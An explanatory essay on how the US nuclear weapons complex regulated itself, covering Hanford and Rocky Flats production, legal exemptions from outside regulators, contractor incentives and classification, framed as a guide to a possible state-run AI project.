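# Self-regulation of the secret US nuclear weapons complex and what it predicts for a state AI project

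## The plants that made the bombs and who ran them

The United States made its nuclear weapons in government-owned plants and laboratories known as the nuclear weapons complex. The Army built the first of them during the Second World War, a civilian agency took them over in 1947, and the complex produced warheads continuously until the end of 1989. According to the Department of Energy's *Closing the Circle on the Splitting of the Atom* (1996), the complex had 16 major facilities at its peak and typically employed more than 100,000 contractor staff. By the mid-1990s the country had spent about $300 billion, in 1995 dollars, on designing, making and testing the weapons.

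For most of those years, the agency that needed the plutonium also wrote the plants' safety rules, inspected the plants, and could keep its findings secret. Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium, and Rocky Flats, outside Denver, shaped it into bomb cores. Both left heavy contamination. In June 1989, in an unusual search of one federal agency's plant by another, FBI agents looked for evidence of environmental crimes at Rocky Flats.

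Some people have proposed that the US government direct the development of the most advanced artificial intelligence under classification, as it once did with the bomb. Such a state AI project might well end up judging its own safety. Whether the weapons plants are a good guide to what would happen then depends on how the plants worked.

### From uranium to bomb core

A nuclear weapon has a core, or pit, of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which conventional explosives crush until a chain reaction starts. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so reactors have to make it, and most of the contamination came from making and purifying it.

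Work at Hanford began with uranium metal, which from 1952 came largely through a government foundry at Fernald, Ohio. Workers sealed the metal in aluminum, and later in zirconium, to make fuel. This step contaminated the soil with acids, solvents and uranium. It also produced much low-level waste, the category for radioactive material that fits none of the more dangerous classes.

The fuel then went into a reactor. Hanford's reactors were huge blocks of graphite with horizontal channels, and workers pushed the fuel slugs in at the front. Inside, atoms of uranium-235 split and released neutrons. Atoms of the more common uranium-238 absorbed some of those neutrons and turned into plutonium-239. The slugs moved gradually through the channels and dropped out at the far side, intensely radioactive because splitting uranium produces unstable fragments called fission products. Hanford ran nine such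 reactors between 1944 and 1987. Together with five at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, they made about 100 metric tons of plutonium. The water that cooled Hanford's reactors contaminated the Columbia River, but most of the radioactivity left the reactors inside the slugs.

Chemical separation released the radioactive material in the slugs. Only a small fraction of the uranium in each slug had become plutonium, so operators dissolved the slugs in acid and extracted the plutonium chemically. Even a small amount of the fission products could kill an unshielded person in a short time, so the operators worked by remote control, behind thick concrete and leaded glass, in long buildings called canyons. The acid liquor that held nearly all the fission products, called high-level waste, went into underground tanks. Far larger volumes of weakly radioactive water went straight onto the ground.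 The Department of Energy's *Linking Legacies* (1997) estimates that Hanford's separation area discharged nearly 350 billion gallons this way between 1945 and 1991.

Chemical separation left far more radioactive waste than any other step in weapons production. In 1996 the Department of Energy estimated from preliminary figures that high-level waste from separation contained almost 99 percent of the radioactivity left over from weapons production. Its fuller count in 1997 attributed more than 85 percent of the radioactivity to separation, along with 71 percent of the contaminated water. The department warned that its attributions were not precise, as the gap between the two figures shows, but separation ranks first in both. The waste from dissolving a given quantity of fuel was highest in the early years and fell by a factor of about 100 between 1945 and 1960.

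Plutonium came out of the canyons in solution. Another Hanford plant turned it into metal, and most of the metal went to Rocky Flats, which opened in 1952 and from 1965 was the only site producing plutonium parts for the stockpile. Machinists there handled the plutonium through rubber gloves fixed to the walls of sealed boxes. They kept the air pressure inside the boxes low so that any leak would flow inward. Because plutonium can catch fire in air, they filled the boxes with inert gas when necessary. The plant's characteristic waste was transuranic, meaning that it contained plutonium or other elements heavier than uranium. The plant also used solvents and toxic metals such as beryllium. When these mixed with radioactive material, they became mixed waste, which is both radioactive and chemically hazardous. Finished cores went by truck to the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assembled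 the warheads and created little radioactive waste.

The main danger at Hanford was therefore vast quantities of intensely radioactive liquid leaking into the ground, while at Rocky Flats it was people inhaling specks of plutonium.

### Measuring radioactivity and dose

The nucleus of an unstable atom eventually decays, releasing a particle or a burst of energy that can damage living cells. Nobody can predict when a given atom will decay, but half of any large number of atoms of the same kind will decay within a fixed time, called the half-life. The half-life is about eight days for iodine-131, about 30 years for cesium-137 and strontium-90, and about 24,000 years for plutonium-239.

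Hanford's engineers designed the older waste tanks for a useful life of 25 years, but the waste stays radioactive for much longer. After the first years, cesium and strontium supply most of the heat and radiation in high-level waste. Their half-lives are about 30 years, so about a tenth of them remains after a century and a thousandth after three centuries. The Department of Energy gives the same two fractions for the waste as a whole. The plutonium and other long-lived traces last for tens of thousands of years beyond that.

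A curie is 37 billion radioactive decays per second, roughly the rate in a gram of radium. Isotopes with shorter half-lives decay faster, so a gram of iodine-131 is about 124,000 curies and a gram of plutonium-239 is about 0.06. A release measured in curies is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which isotope was released.

The curie describes a radioactive source, not the harm to a person standing near it. The rad measures the energy that radiation deposits in tissue (100 ergs in each gram), and the rem adjusts the rad for biological damage. A rad of gamma rays counts as one rem, while a rad of alpha particles, which plutonium emits, counts as 20 under present practice. Alpha particles cannot get through skin, but they can damage lung tissue if plutonium is inhaled. A person in the United States receives about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources such as radon and cosmic rays, so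 one rem is about three years' worth. Scientists have since moved to other units (100 rem make one sievert), but the documents of the period use the old ones.

### Owners and operators

The government owned the plants throughout, but the agency in charge changed three times. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian body, took over from the Army's Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the bomb, at the start of 1947. In October 1974 President Ford signed a law that broke up the AEC, and on January 19, 1975 its weapons plants passed to the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA). The Department of Energy (DOE) absorbed ERDA on October 1, 1977 and has owned the complex since.

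None of these agencies ran the plants itself. Each hired companies as operating contractors.

| Owner | Hanford | Rocky Flats |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, to 1946 | DuPont; General Electric from September 1946 | not yet built |
| AEC, 1947–1975 | General Electric to the mid-1960s, then several firms, with Atlantic Richfield in charge of separation from 1967 | Dow Chemical |
| ERDA, 1975–1977 | Atlantic Richfield (separation) | Dow to mid-1975, then Rockwell |
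| DOE, from 1977 | Rockwell (separation and waste) to 1987, then Westinghouse | Rockwell to the end of 1989, then EG&G |

For a decade, then, Rockwell worked at both ends of the plutonium chain.

The government owned the plants but had less control over them than ownership suggests. *The U.S. Department of Energy and the Cold War* (Fehner 1998), by the department's own historian, describes a layered agency in which headquarters in Washington set overall policy, semi-autonomous field offices directed the contractors, and the contractors had wide latitude in running the plants. At Savannah River, government officials at times had to ask the company's permission to visit the site. ERDA and DOE largely kept this structure. An agency in that position depends heavily on what its contractors choose to report, a weakness in addition to any conflict of interest in the agency itself.

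### One agency for bombs, reactors and safety

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave one commission the job of making plutonium and the job of protecting people from it. That looks strange now, but the debate in Congress was about whether soldiers or civilians should control nuclear weapons, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what they could do. The Army favored a first bill that would have given officers considerable power. Scientists campaigned against it, and Congress instead passed Senator Brien McMahon's bill, which became the Act and put civilians in charge.

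The Act also made nuclear technology a government monopoly. That goes a long way to explain why a separate regulator had so little place in the debate: there was no private nuclear industry to regulate, and the few people who understood the hazards were mostly inside the program already, working on secret information. Congress gave the commission the power to set safety standards because nobody else seemed able to use it. (Later statutes, and the commission's reading of them, kept other regulators away from the weapons plants.)

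Promoting civilian reactors was at first a minor part of the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) job. Fehner and Holl (1994), in *The Department of Energy, 1977-1994*, describe federal nuclear work as almost exclusively military until the mid-1950s. The main conflict between promotion and regulation came with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let private companies build nuclear power stations and required the AEC to both encourage and license them. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Controlling the Atom* (1984), the AEC remained the main federal agency responsible for public health and safety in this field until 1975.

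Meanwhile, the agency also had to produce bombs. Hanford added five reactors to its original three between 1948 and 1955, and American uranium ore production rose from 38,000 tons in 1948 to 5.2 million tons in 1958. Rocky Flats expanded too. Jack Weaver, who started there in 1961, told the department that the plant went from a couple of shifts five days a week to working around the clock every day; the workforce grew from 1,430 to about 2,500 within a year of his arrival.

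The pressure to produce eased by the mid-1960s, when the once scarce materials had become abundant. The AEC closed Hanford's eight older reactors between 1964 and 1971, and Hanford's main separation plant stood idle from 1972 until an arms buildup brought it back in 1983. That slack decade makes it harder to blame everything on the urgency of the Cold War.

In April 1948 the AEC's own Safety and Industrial Health Advisory Board, 12 men whom the commission had asked to look at its plants, reported that there were almost no periodic measurements, even simple ones, of stream pollution below the plants. The board wrote that the way the plants disposed of contaminated waste, "if continued for decades, presents the gravest of problems." The practice did continue for decades, and the Department of Energy later conceded that the arms race had put production ahead of waste control. The board also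 expected that the AEC's operations would become "public property" before long and that the commission would have to answer to public health authorities, but that took some 40 years. Secrecy covered much of the work until well into the 1980s, according to PBS's *The Cold War's toxic legacy*.

The commission could set such a report aside because it regulated itself. Under self-regulation, the agency that runs an activity also sets its safety rules, inspects it and decides on penalties, whereas external regulation gives those powers to a body that is not responsible for production. A self-regulating agency can have strict rules and conscientious inspectors, as the AEC did. But when safety and output conflict, the same officials decide between them, and nobody outside the agency can overrule them.

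When Congress broke up the AEC in 1974, it gave regulation of civilian power stations to a new, independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission and left the weapons plants with ERDA. Hanford's N Reactor stayed under the agency that owned it, even though it made steam that generated electricity for civilian customers as well as plutonium for weapons.

Self-regulation may fail more badly in some areas than in others. In a 1996 article, Department of Energy historians Terrence Fehner and F. G. Gosling argued that the department's record had historically been stronger on safety than on the environment, according to the department's summary. The department employed both men, which is a reason for some caution, but the claim is plausible. A manager learns of an injured machinist the same day, whereas waste seeping toward a river may not cause concern until decades later, after the manager has retired.

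### Dates, 1943 to 1992

- 1943: The Manhattan Project starts building Hanford, with DuPont as contractor.
- 1944: Hanford's B Reactor and its first separation plant start up. Their plutonium goes into the first test explosion, in July 1945, and the Nagasaki bomb.
- 1947: The AEC takes over from the Army.
- 1952: Rocky Flats begins making bomb parts.
- 1954: Congress opens nuclear power to private companies.
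- 1964–1971: The AEC shuts Hanford's eight older reactors.
- 1975: ERDA takes over the weapons plants, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission takes over the civilian ones.
- 1977: DOE replaces ERDA.
- 1983: Hanford resumes chemical separation.
- 1987: The N Reactor closes.
- 1988: Congress creates the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to advise on safety at DOE's weapons sites. The last US production reactor stops.
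- 1989: The FBI raids Rocky Flats in June. In December the plant ships its last plutonium core.
- 1992: Rockwell pleads guilty to environmental crimes at Rocky Flats, and DOE announces that it will stop separating plutonium from spent fuel.

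## Why no outside regulator had authority over the plants

Between 1946 and 1976, several statutes and the agency lawyers' interpretations of them gradually exempted the weapons plants from outside regulation. The statutes were fairly clear about radioactive material, and DOE still regulates its own nuclear safety. The department's claim to an exemption for ordinary chemical waste was much weaker because it relied on a strained reading of one clause, and a judge rejected that reading in 1984.

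### The atomic energy laws

The AEC set safety standards under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and wrote them into its production contracts. Noakes, an employee of a DOE contractor, concludes in the law-by-law survey *Regulation and NRC Licensing of DOE Privatization Activities* that the Act in effect made the commission its own regulator.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required private reactor owners, such as electric utilities, to get a license from the AEC, which could refuse it, attach conditions to it or revoke it. But Congress exempted companies working "under contract with and for the account of the Commission," so General Electric, which was running eight reactors at Hanford by 1955, did not need one. There was some logic in this, since the AEC would only have been giving itself permission by licensing its own contractor. But the exemption meant that nobody outside the agency ever had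 to approve a weapons plant before it started up.

In 1965 Congress added a sentence to a section of the Act that dealt with electric power, stating that the section gave no federal, state or local agency authority to "regulate, control, or restrict any activities of the Commission." DOE later cited this sentence as a general ban on state regulation of its plants. DOE's opponents thought it concerned only electricity.

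Congress could have put the weapons plants under the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission when it split up the AEC in 1974, but it gave the commission authority over only four narrow types of government facility: demonstration breeder reactors, certain other reactors, stores for high-level waste from licensed plants, and stores expressly authorized for long-term storage of the agency's own high-level waste. According to Noakes, no such facilities existed yet.

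### Workplace safety

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 created a federal workplace inspectorate, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). One section excluded working conditions over which another federal agency already exercised authority "to prescribe or enforce" safety standards. Under that wording, an agency that prescribed standards could qualify however poorly it enforced them. The AEC had been prescribing standards since the 1940s, and in a 1974 letter OSHA agreed that the commission's sites were exempt. *Cleanup Worker Protection at the DOE Nuclear Weapons Complex* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1993), a study for Congress, found that DOE was the only federal agency claiming this exemption.

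A 1983 DOE order required contractors to follow OSHA's standards, and sometimes stricter ones. But OSHA's *Evaluation of the U.S. Department of Energy's Occupational Safety and Health Program* (1990), which the department had requested, found that DOE enforced the order mainly by threatening to cancel a contract or not renew it. That threat was hard to use over a minor hazard such as a missing guardrail. DOE also had very few staff to find such hazards. The eight field offices that OSHA visited had 47 occupational safety and health posts in total, 21 of them in Nevada. The Richland office, which oversaw Hanford, had two. The Office of Technology Assessment found that from 1980 to August 1991 Richland's staff for industrial hygiene, the control of harmful workplace exposures, amounted to half of one full-time job.

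The consequences for workers are less clear than they appear from these numbers. OSHA wrote that a significant gap in safety, health and environmental performance had opened between DOE's contractors and the rest of American industry. Yet it also ranked the contractors' safety and health performance as "average" for industries of their size, which is hard to reconcile with the first judgment. The "average" ranking fits the view of DOE's own historians that its record was better on safety than on the environment. But OSHA also caught some contractors breaking the recording rules to keep their injury rates artificially low.

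The exemption is still in force. According to OSHA's current guidance page, *Department of Energy (DOE) and Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)*, OSHA generally has no authority over employees of DOE's contractors, and a 2006 DOE rule covers them instead.

### The clause in the hazardous waste act

The environmental statutes of the 1970s generally required federal facilities to follow the same rules as everyone else. DOE accepted that the Clean Water Act bound its plants, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave discharge permits to some of them. But in 1976 the Supreme Court held, in a case involving Rocky Flats, that EPA could not use the act to regulate radioactive materials covered by the Atomic Energy Act, such as plutonium. EPA could still limit the chromium that a weapons plant discharged into a creek.

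The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA), also of 1976, requires anyone who treats, stores or disposes of hazardous waste to get a permit from EPA or from a state whose program EPA has approved. Officials can inspect the sites and see the records, and private citizens can sue violators, including the federal government. The Act's definition of waste excludes the main nuclear materials, so the dispute with DOE was about chemicals, such as the solvents and metals from machining and electroplating.

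DOE relied on one clause in RCRA to resist outside regulation. The clause says that RCRA does not apply to any activity subject to the Atomic Energy Act, "except to the extent that such application (or regulation) is not inconsistent" with that Act's requirements. This means that RCRA applies to nuclear activities except where it conflicts with the Atomic Energy Act. EPA read the clause this way and wanted to look for conflicts one rule at a time.

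DOE compared the Atomic Energy Act and RCRA as whole systems and concluded that they could not be reconciled, so RCRA did not apply to its plants at all. RCRA let states issue permits, but the Atomic Energy Act gave them no say over federal plants. RCRA left waste standards to EPA and the states, but the Atomic Energy Act left them to DOE. RCRA opened waste records to officials and, in general, to the public, but the Atomic Energy Act kept weapons data secret. In each case the conflict was that RCRA would let outsiders in, so DOE was in effect treating self-regulation as a requirement of the Atomic Energy Act. In December 1982 it ordered its plants to follow EPA's waste rules "to the extent practicable," but said they were not bound to.

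The two agencies took the question to the Justice Department, which sided with EPA in *Application of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act* (February 1984). The decision depended on the purpose of the words "except to the extent," which DOE said Congress had meant for privately owned nuclear power stations. The Justice Department pointed out that the clause did not distinguish between public and private plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could have used DOE's reasoning to exempt the private stations too, and the exception would then have covered nothing. Congress had also allowed the President to exempt a federal facility "in the paramount interest of the United States," a power that DOE would hardly have needed if its plants were already exempt.

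The opinion did leave DOE some protection. A RCRA rule would have to yield if it required the release of secret weapons data, prevented work that the Atomic Energy Act authorized, or clashed with operating needs unique to making nuclear material. The Justice Department also doubted that a state could shut a weapons plant by refusing it a permit.

### Mercury at Oak Ridge

By then the question was already in court because of events at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Y-12 made weapons components in about 260 buildings on 600 acres, and it had used large amounts of mercury to separate lithium for hydrogen bombs. Early in 1983 a federal employee publicly alleged pollution at Oak Ridge. In May DOE admitted that the plant had lost about two million pounds of mercury, some 900 metric tons, between 1950 and 1977.

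In September two environmental groups, the Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation and the Natural Resources Defense Council, sued DOE and its secretary, Donald Hodel. The State of Tennessee joined them. DOE acknowledged that it had neither a federal nor a state permit for Y-12's hazardous waste, and both sides asked Chief Judge Robert Taylor to decide the case on the law, without a trial. He ruled in April 1984. The Justice Department had rejected the claim of total exemption two months earlier, but he still had to address it.

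In the District Court, E.D. Tennessee's *Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation, Inc. v. Hodel* (1984), Taylor went through DOE's three conflicts in turn. He did not accept that state regulation was incompatible with the Atomic Energy Act, because Y-12 was already subject to state and local rules under several other environmental laws, including those on clean air and drinking water. On standards, he found that the Atomic Energy Act allowed DOE to make safety rules but did not give it the exclusive right to do so. He cited an earlier case for the point that DOE's rule-making power was discretionary. (So for radioactive material, where DOE did have the field to itself, the only body able to write rules for the plants had no legal duty to write them.)

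Secrecy was DOE's best argument, and Taylor agreed that RCRA would have to give way if it forced the disclosure of secret weapons data. But he held that DOE had to show that RCRA would do this, and DOE had only asserted it. He wrote that he could no more assume it than he could assume that RCRA would force private companies to reveal their trade secrets. If secrecy was at stake, DOE could ask the President for an exemption, which it had apparently never done.

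DOE also lost on water pollution. Its 1974 permit covered four discharge points at Y-12, but the plant was also discharging without a permit at a waste pond, an oil pond, a site where it spread waste oil on land, and more than 200 pipes into Upper East Fork Poplar Creek. DOE argued that one permit covered the whole plant unless someone had challenged it within 90 days of issue. Taylor disagreed because the Clean Water Act required a permit for every point of discharge.

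He imposed no fines and did not order the plant to stop, because Y-12 was "a unique and essential element" of the country's nuclear defense and DOE had begun to reduce the harm. He ordered DOE to apply for the missing permits "with all deliberate speed."

The ruling gave outside regulators authority over chemical waste at the weapons plants, and Resources for the Future, a research institute, calls it the most notable of the decisions that did so. Almost all of the 27 years in which Y-12 lost mercury came before RCRA existed, so the law could not have prevented the losses in those years. Private chemical plants had no federal hazardous waste law to obey in the 1950s either. But after 1976, a regulator could have changed how soon DOE looked for the contamination and whom it told.

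### Waste that was both chemical and radioactive

Taylor had ruled that RCRA covered chemicals, while DOE kept control of nuclear materials. But weapons plants produced a great deal of mixed waste, such as solvent contaminated with plutonium, and the ruling did not clearly say which category it belonged to. If a trace of plutonium exempted a drum of solvent from RCRA, much of Rocky Flats would have remained exempt too.

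Colorado, EPA and DOE reached a compromise for that plant in July 1986. The Justice Department, which helped negotiate the compromise, later said that RCRA would govern mixed waste there except where RCRA was inconsistent with the Atomic Energy Act. A 1987 federal rule applied a similar division to all DOE sites, putting the chemical part of the waste under EPA and the states and the radioactive part under the Atomic Energy Act.

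The dispute then turned to what counted as waste. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued over material stored at Rocky Flats. In April 1990 it won a ruling that when hazardous waste is mixed with other waste, the whole mixture falls under RCRA, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Sierra Club v. Department of Energy* (1990). A second ruling, *Sierra Club v. Department of Energy* (1991), found that DOE had been storing mixed residues there illegally, without a permit. RCRA was 15 years old by then. DOE kept authority over the radioactive material itself throughout.

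### Why EPA could not sue

Even where EPA's rules applied to the plants, EPA could not sue DOE. Lawyers in the EPA regional office responsible for Tennessee concluded in August 1983 that it could, but the Justice Department rejected that view in December 1985 in reply to a House subcommittee.

The Justice Department's *Ability of the Environmental Protection Agency to Sue Another Government Agency* (1985) bases its argument on the constitutional rule that federal courts may decide only genuine disputes between opposing parties. The heads of EPA and DOE both serve at the President's pleasure, so the President can settle a legal disagreement between them by telling one to give way. A lawsuit between them would therefore be the government suing itself, and a judge who ruled on it would be making a decision that belongs to the President.

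EPA's lawyers had collected cases in which parts of the government faced each other in court, including the one in which a special prosecutor obtained President Nixon's tapes. The Justice Department argued that none of them applied. Some involved independent commissions, whose members the President could not fire at will. In others the real opponent was a private company, and in the tapes case Nixon had a personal interest in the outcome. The department also cited two 1985 rulings in which courts refused to let companies sued by EPA bring in other federal agencies as defendants. None of these precedents was a suit by EPA against DOE, so the question was never fully settled. But the Justice Department conducts EPA's litigation, and EPA could not bring such a suit without the department's lawyers.

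The 1985 letter said that DOE's compliance with the law was for the executive branch to arrange internally, not that DOE was free to break the law. Under a 1978 presidential order, disputes that the agencies could not resolve went to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews agencies' spending. The Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Environmental Laws at Federal Facilities* reports that the Justice Department also stopped EPA from issuing binding orders to another agency without that agency's consent. EPA could do little beyond persuading agencies and hoping that states and citizens would enforce the agreements it negotiated.

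States and citizens could sue, as the Oak Ridge case showed, but they had trouble getting fines. Sovereign immunity prevents anyone from collecting a penalty from the federal government unless Congress has agreed to it, and most courts held that RCRA's wording did not give that consent. In a 1992 case between DOE and Ohio, the Supreme Court confirmed that states could not fine federal agencies for past violations of RCRA or the Clean Water Act, according to EPA's summary. Congress changed the rule for hazardous waste later that year.

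EPA could also proceed against the private companies that ran the plants, because the constitutional objection did not apply to them. In practice, the companies' contracts made such action largely ineffective.

### Who paid when something went wrong

The AEC and its successors recruited operating contractors for skills the government lacked, at a time when nobody fully understood the risks, and gave them generous terms in return. The government reimbursed their costs, so they did not lose money when a job ran over budget. It also indemnified them, agreeing to pay most of the claims and costs arising from accidents. Their profit came mainly from fees. Under the usual arrangement, the cost-plus-award-fee contract, DOE paid the costs, sometimes a fixed base fee, and an additional fee that depended on its own rating of the contractor's performance.

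With few exceptions, DOE also covered its contractors' environmental fines, settlements and legal costs, according to *Contractors Should Be Accountable for Environmental Performance* (1989), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Defense Department made the contractors running its plants pay these themselves. So if EPA fined a company running a DOE plant, the money usually moved from one federal account to another.

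That left the award fee as the main financial incentive for safety. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1989) reviewed six DOE facilities for fiscal years 1987 and 1988. The department rated five of the six contractors very good or excellent overall, and all six received fees, from $1.4 million to nearly $10 million. Rockwell also scored well at Rocky Flats despite significant safety and environmental problems.

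OSHA's explanation for such ratings was that DOE's field offices were effectively grading themselves. The field offices were responsible for their contractors' safety and also reported on it to Washington. "In effect," OSHA wrote, "if the M&O contractor fails, they fail." M&O contractors were the companies that managed and operated the plants. Washington could do little to correct a generous rating. The headquarters safety office had 14 people with job titles in occupational safety and health, and it could not issue penalties or directly change an award fee.

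### What a manager stood to lose by reporting a hazard

Suppose a manager at a separation plant finds a badly corroded waste pipe. The manager can either stop the line for a month to repair it or make a note and wait for the next scheduled shutdown.

The government reimburses the company for repairs, so their cost doesn't deter it from making them. In this respect the contract is better for safety than ordinary business, where repairs come out of profit. But the money still comes from the plant's budget, and the people who control that budget also want the plant to produce plutonium.

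Fixing the pipe would also stop production for a month. If the plant misses DOE's output goals, the field office will notice at once and the award fee may fall. If the manager waits and the pipe fails, indemnity covers most of the claims and DOE will probably pay any fine, though the company might lose part of a later fee.

The manager also has to consider that the report goes to a field office whose own rating suffers when the contractor's does. No outside inspector is likely to find the pipe independently. If an employee sees it and complains to DOE, the department may send the complaint back to the contractor, as OSHA found it had done in some cases.

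In a made-up example, a month's stoppage costs a company $300,000, and an unreported hazard has a one in ten chance of coming to light through an accident or an inspection. An ordinary chemical company also pays $400,000 for the repair, so acting costs it $700,000. If the hazard comes to light, the company faces $10 million in claims, fines and cleanup, so silence costs it $1 million on average, and acting is cheaper. A weapons contractor that acts loses only the $300,000 in fees. If the hazard comes to light, the government pays the $10 million and the contractor loses perhaps another $1 million in fees, so silence costs it $100,000 on average, and waiting is cheaper.

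A contractor does better financially by reporting a problem when the fee at risk is less than the chance of discovery multiplied by its loss on discovery. Indemnity and reimbursed fines reduced the loss, and the exclusion of outside inspectors reduced the chance. In the example, an inspector who raised the chance of discovery from one in ten to one in two would bring the average cost of silence to $500,000, so the contractor would do better to report the pipe even under the same contract. It would also do better to report if it had to bear a third of the $10 million.

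Real managers are not this calculating. Many of them worked next to the hazard, and professional pride also matters. A company could also lose its contract, although deciding whether to renew gave DOE only crude control. Still, something close to the pattern occurred at Hanford between 1987 and 1992, when workers breathed vapors from the waste tanks in at least 16 separate incidents. Several exposures put workers in the hospital, and at least one worker permanently lost some lung function. DOE still paid the contractor an award fee of almost $5 million in 1991. A former head of OSHA, reviewing the record for the Office of Technology Assessment, thought that his old agency would have treated the repeated failures as willful violations, possibly criminal ones.

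The comparison with the Defense Department suggests that the contracts were only part of the problem. Defense made its contractors pay their own fines, yet GAO found that contractors of the two departments were charged with nearly identical RCRA violations. Similar charges do not prove similar rates of violation, but they suggest that making contractors pay was not enough on its own. GAO also found that neither department's regulations required officials to consider environmental compliance when they set award fees, so a contractor at a defense plant could pay a fine and still earn its bonus.

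## How classification and internal reporting kept hazards out of view

The manager with the corroded pipe had little reason to fear discovery, partly because few people could lawfully read about the plant's pipes. Federal law made most facts about producing plutonium secret, including many that were relevant to safety.

### Restricted Data and need-to-know

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category of secrets called Restricted Data. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material such as plutonium, and using that material for power, unless the AEC had decided that the data was safe to publish. An official has to decide to classify an ordinary military secret, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, so people call it "born secret." If a Hanford engineer worked out a new figure for the plant's output, that figure was secret before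 anyone else saw it.

In 1954 Congress told the AEC to determine from time to time what it could publish "without undue risk" to national defense. But information that was born secret often stayed secret, according to the 1995 *ACHRE Report* of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments. President Clinton appointed the committee after press reports in late 1993 about government experiments on people.

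Nobody could read such secrets without a clearance, which the government granted after investigating a person's background. The Manhattan Project had reportedly investigated some 400,000 employees by August 1945 and cleared about 600 companies (Relyea 2017). Approved employees had to read and sign either the Espionage Act or a special secrecy agreement.

Under the need-to-know rule, even people with clearances see only the secrets their jobs require. This is a sensible defense against spies, because one disloyal employee can betray only a small part of the program. But it also means that an employee who notices something odd in one building can't easily find out whether the same thing has happened in another.

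Suppose that in 1955 an engineer wrote a report on excessive iodine from the stack of a Hanford separation plant. To explain the problem, the engineer would probably have had to state how much fuel the plant was dissolving, which was Restricted Data. The plant's managers, officials in the AEC's field office and a few people in Washington could have read the report. It would have been a crime to show it to a machinist at Rocky Flats, even one with a clearance, or to a county health officer, a doctor treating farmers downwind, or a state inspector whom the AEC had not cleared.

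### Estimating plutonium output from iodine

The AEC had a military reason to keep such a report secret. The iodine-131 that left Hanford's stacks came from the same fuel as the plutonium, so a foreign government that measured the iodine might be able to estimate how many bombs the United States could build.

The amount of iodine-131 in a reactor can be calculated from the reactor's power in megawatts of heat. One megawatt requires about 31 million billion fissions a second. About 2.9 percent of fissions yield iodine-131, so each megawatt produces roughly 900,000 billion iodine-131 atoms a second. The iodine builds up until as many atoms decay each second as fission creates. Dividing that rate by 37 billion, the number of decays per second in a curie, gives about 24,200 curies per megawatt. *Iodine-131 Releases from the Hanford Site, 1944 Through 1947* (Heeb 1993) uses this figure and notes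 that a reactor comes within 1 percent of it after 53 days.

A reactor's plutonium output depends on its power and how long it runs. Splitting about one gram of uranium-235 releases one megawatt-day of heat, which is one megawatt sustained for a day. Each fission releases about 2.4 neutrons. One has to split another uranium-235 atom to keep the chain reaction going, and the reactor's materials absorb some of the others without making plutonium. In reactors like Hanford's, this leaves slightly less than one neutron per fission to turn uranium-238 into plutonium, so a megawatt-day usually yields about 0.9 grams of plutonium.

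At its design power of 250 megawatts, an early Hanford reactor held about six million curies of iodine-131 and made a little over 200 grams of plutonium a day. The iodine stayed in the fuel until the separation plants dissolved it. Operators first stored the fuel for weeks or months, a step they called cooling, to let much of the iodine decay. The table shows how much iodine remains in a batch of fuel that was producing one megawatt when it left the reactor.

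| Days of cooling | Iodine-131 left (curies) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 24,200 |
| 30 | 1,800 |
| 60 | 140 |
| 90 | 10 |

Hanford cooled some fuel for only about 30 days in 1945 and normally for about 90 days by the end of the decade. (The exception was the Green Run, a secret experiment of 1949 with fuel cooled for 16 days, which the public learned about from documents released in 1986, according to Nuclear Monitor's *New documents reveal story behind green run* (1992).)

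Suppose a foreign agent outside the fence works out from air samples that the plant released 1,000 curies of iodine while dissolving one batch of fuel. The agent guesses that half of the batch's iodine went up the stack, so the batch would have held 2,000 curies when it dissolved. The fuel had been producing about 1.1 megawatts if it had cooled for 30 days, or about 4.4 megawatts if it had cooled for 46. The agent also has to guess how long the fuel spent in the reactor, because the iodine levels off after two months while the plutonium keeps accumulating. The same air samples would therefore be consistent with about 100 grams of plutonium, from 100 days at 1.1 megawatts, or about 800 grams, from 200 days at 4.4 megawatts.

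Hanford's iodine releases were hard to estimate even with the plant's own records. Heeb, who was estimating them for a study of the doses that Hanford's neighbors received, listed seven inputs that the calculation required, including the cooling time, the fractions of iodine that escaped during and after dissolving, and the fraction that condensed at the bottom of the stack. Some of this information was missing, so Heeb drew values at random from plausible ranges and repeated the calculation 100 times. The result was about 70 percent higher than an estimate the project had made from monthly averages two years earlier, before researchers found the daily records. A foreign agent would have had neither set of records, and would also have had to work out how the wind had diluted the iodine.

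Iodine would have been an especially misleading guide to changes in Hanford's output. In Heeb's figures, monthly releases fell by more than 99 percent between September 1945 and December 1947. Much of that fall was due to longer cooling, but an agent who used iodine to estimate output would have concluded that Hanford had almost closed.

Krypton-85 is a much better gauge of plutonium production than iodine. It also escapes when fuel dissolves, but its half-life is nearly 11 years, so a few months of cooling hardly change how much is released. Western analysts have used it to estimate Soviet production. The AEC therefore had reason to worry that releases could reveal output, but the argument was weaker for iodine, which caused most of the neighbors' dose.

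The safety records were also hard to separate from the production records. Heeb relied on the reactors' daily power logs and handwritten plutonium ledgers, the very documents a spy would have wanted. But a cleared scientist could have done the calculation and published only the result. An annual total in curies, or an estimated dose to a child who drank local milk, would have been of little use to Moscow without the cooling times.

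### Publicity and lawsuits

The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that the classification rules the AEC inherited from the Army in 1947 told officials to protect the "prestige" of the government as well as military information. Officials could classify information as Confidential if it might damage the government, even if it did not endanger national security.

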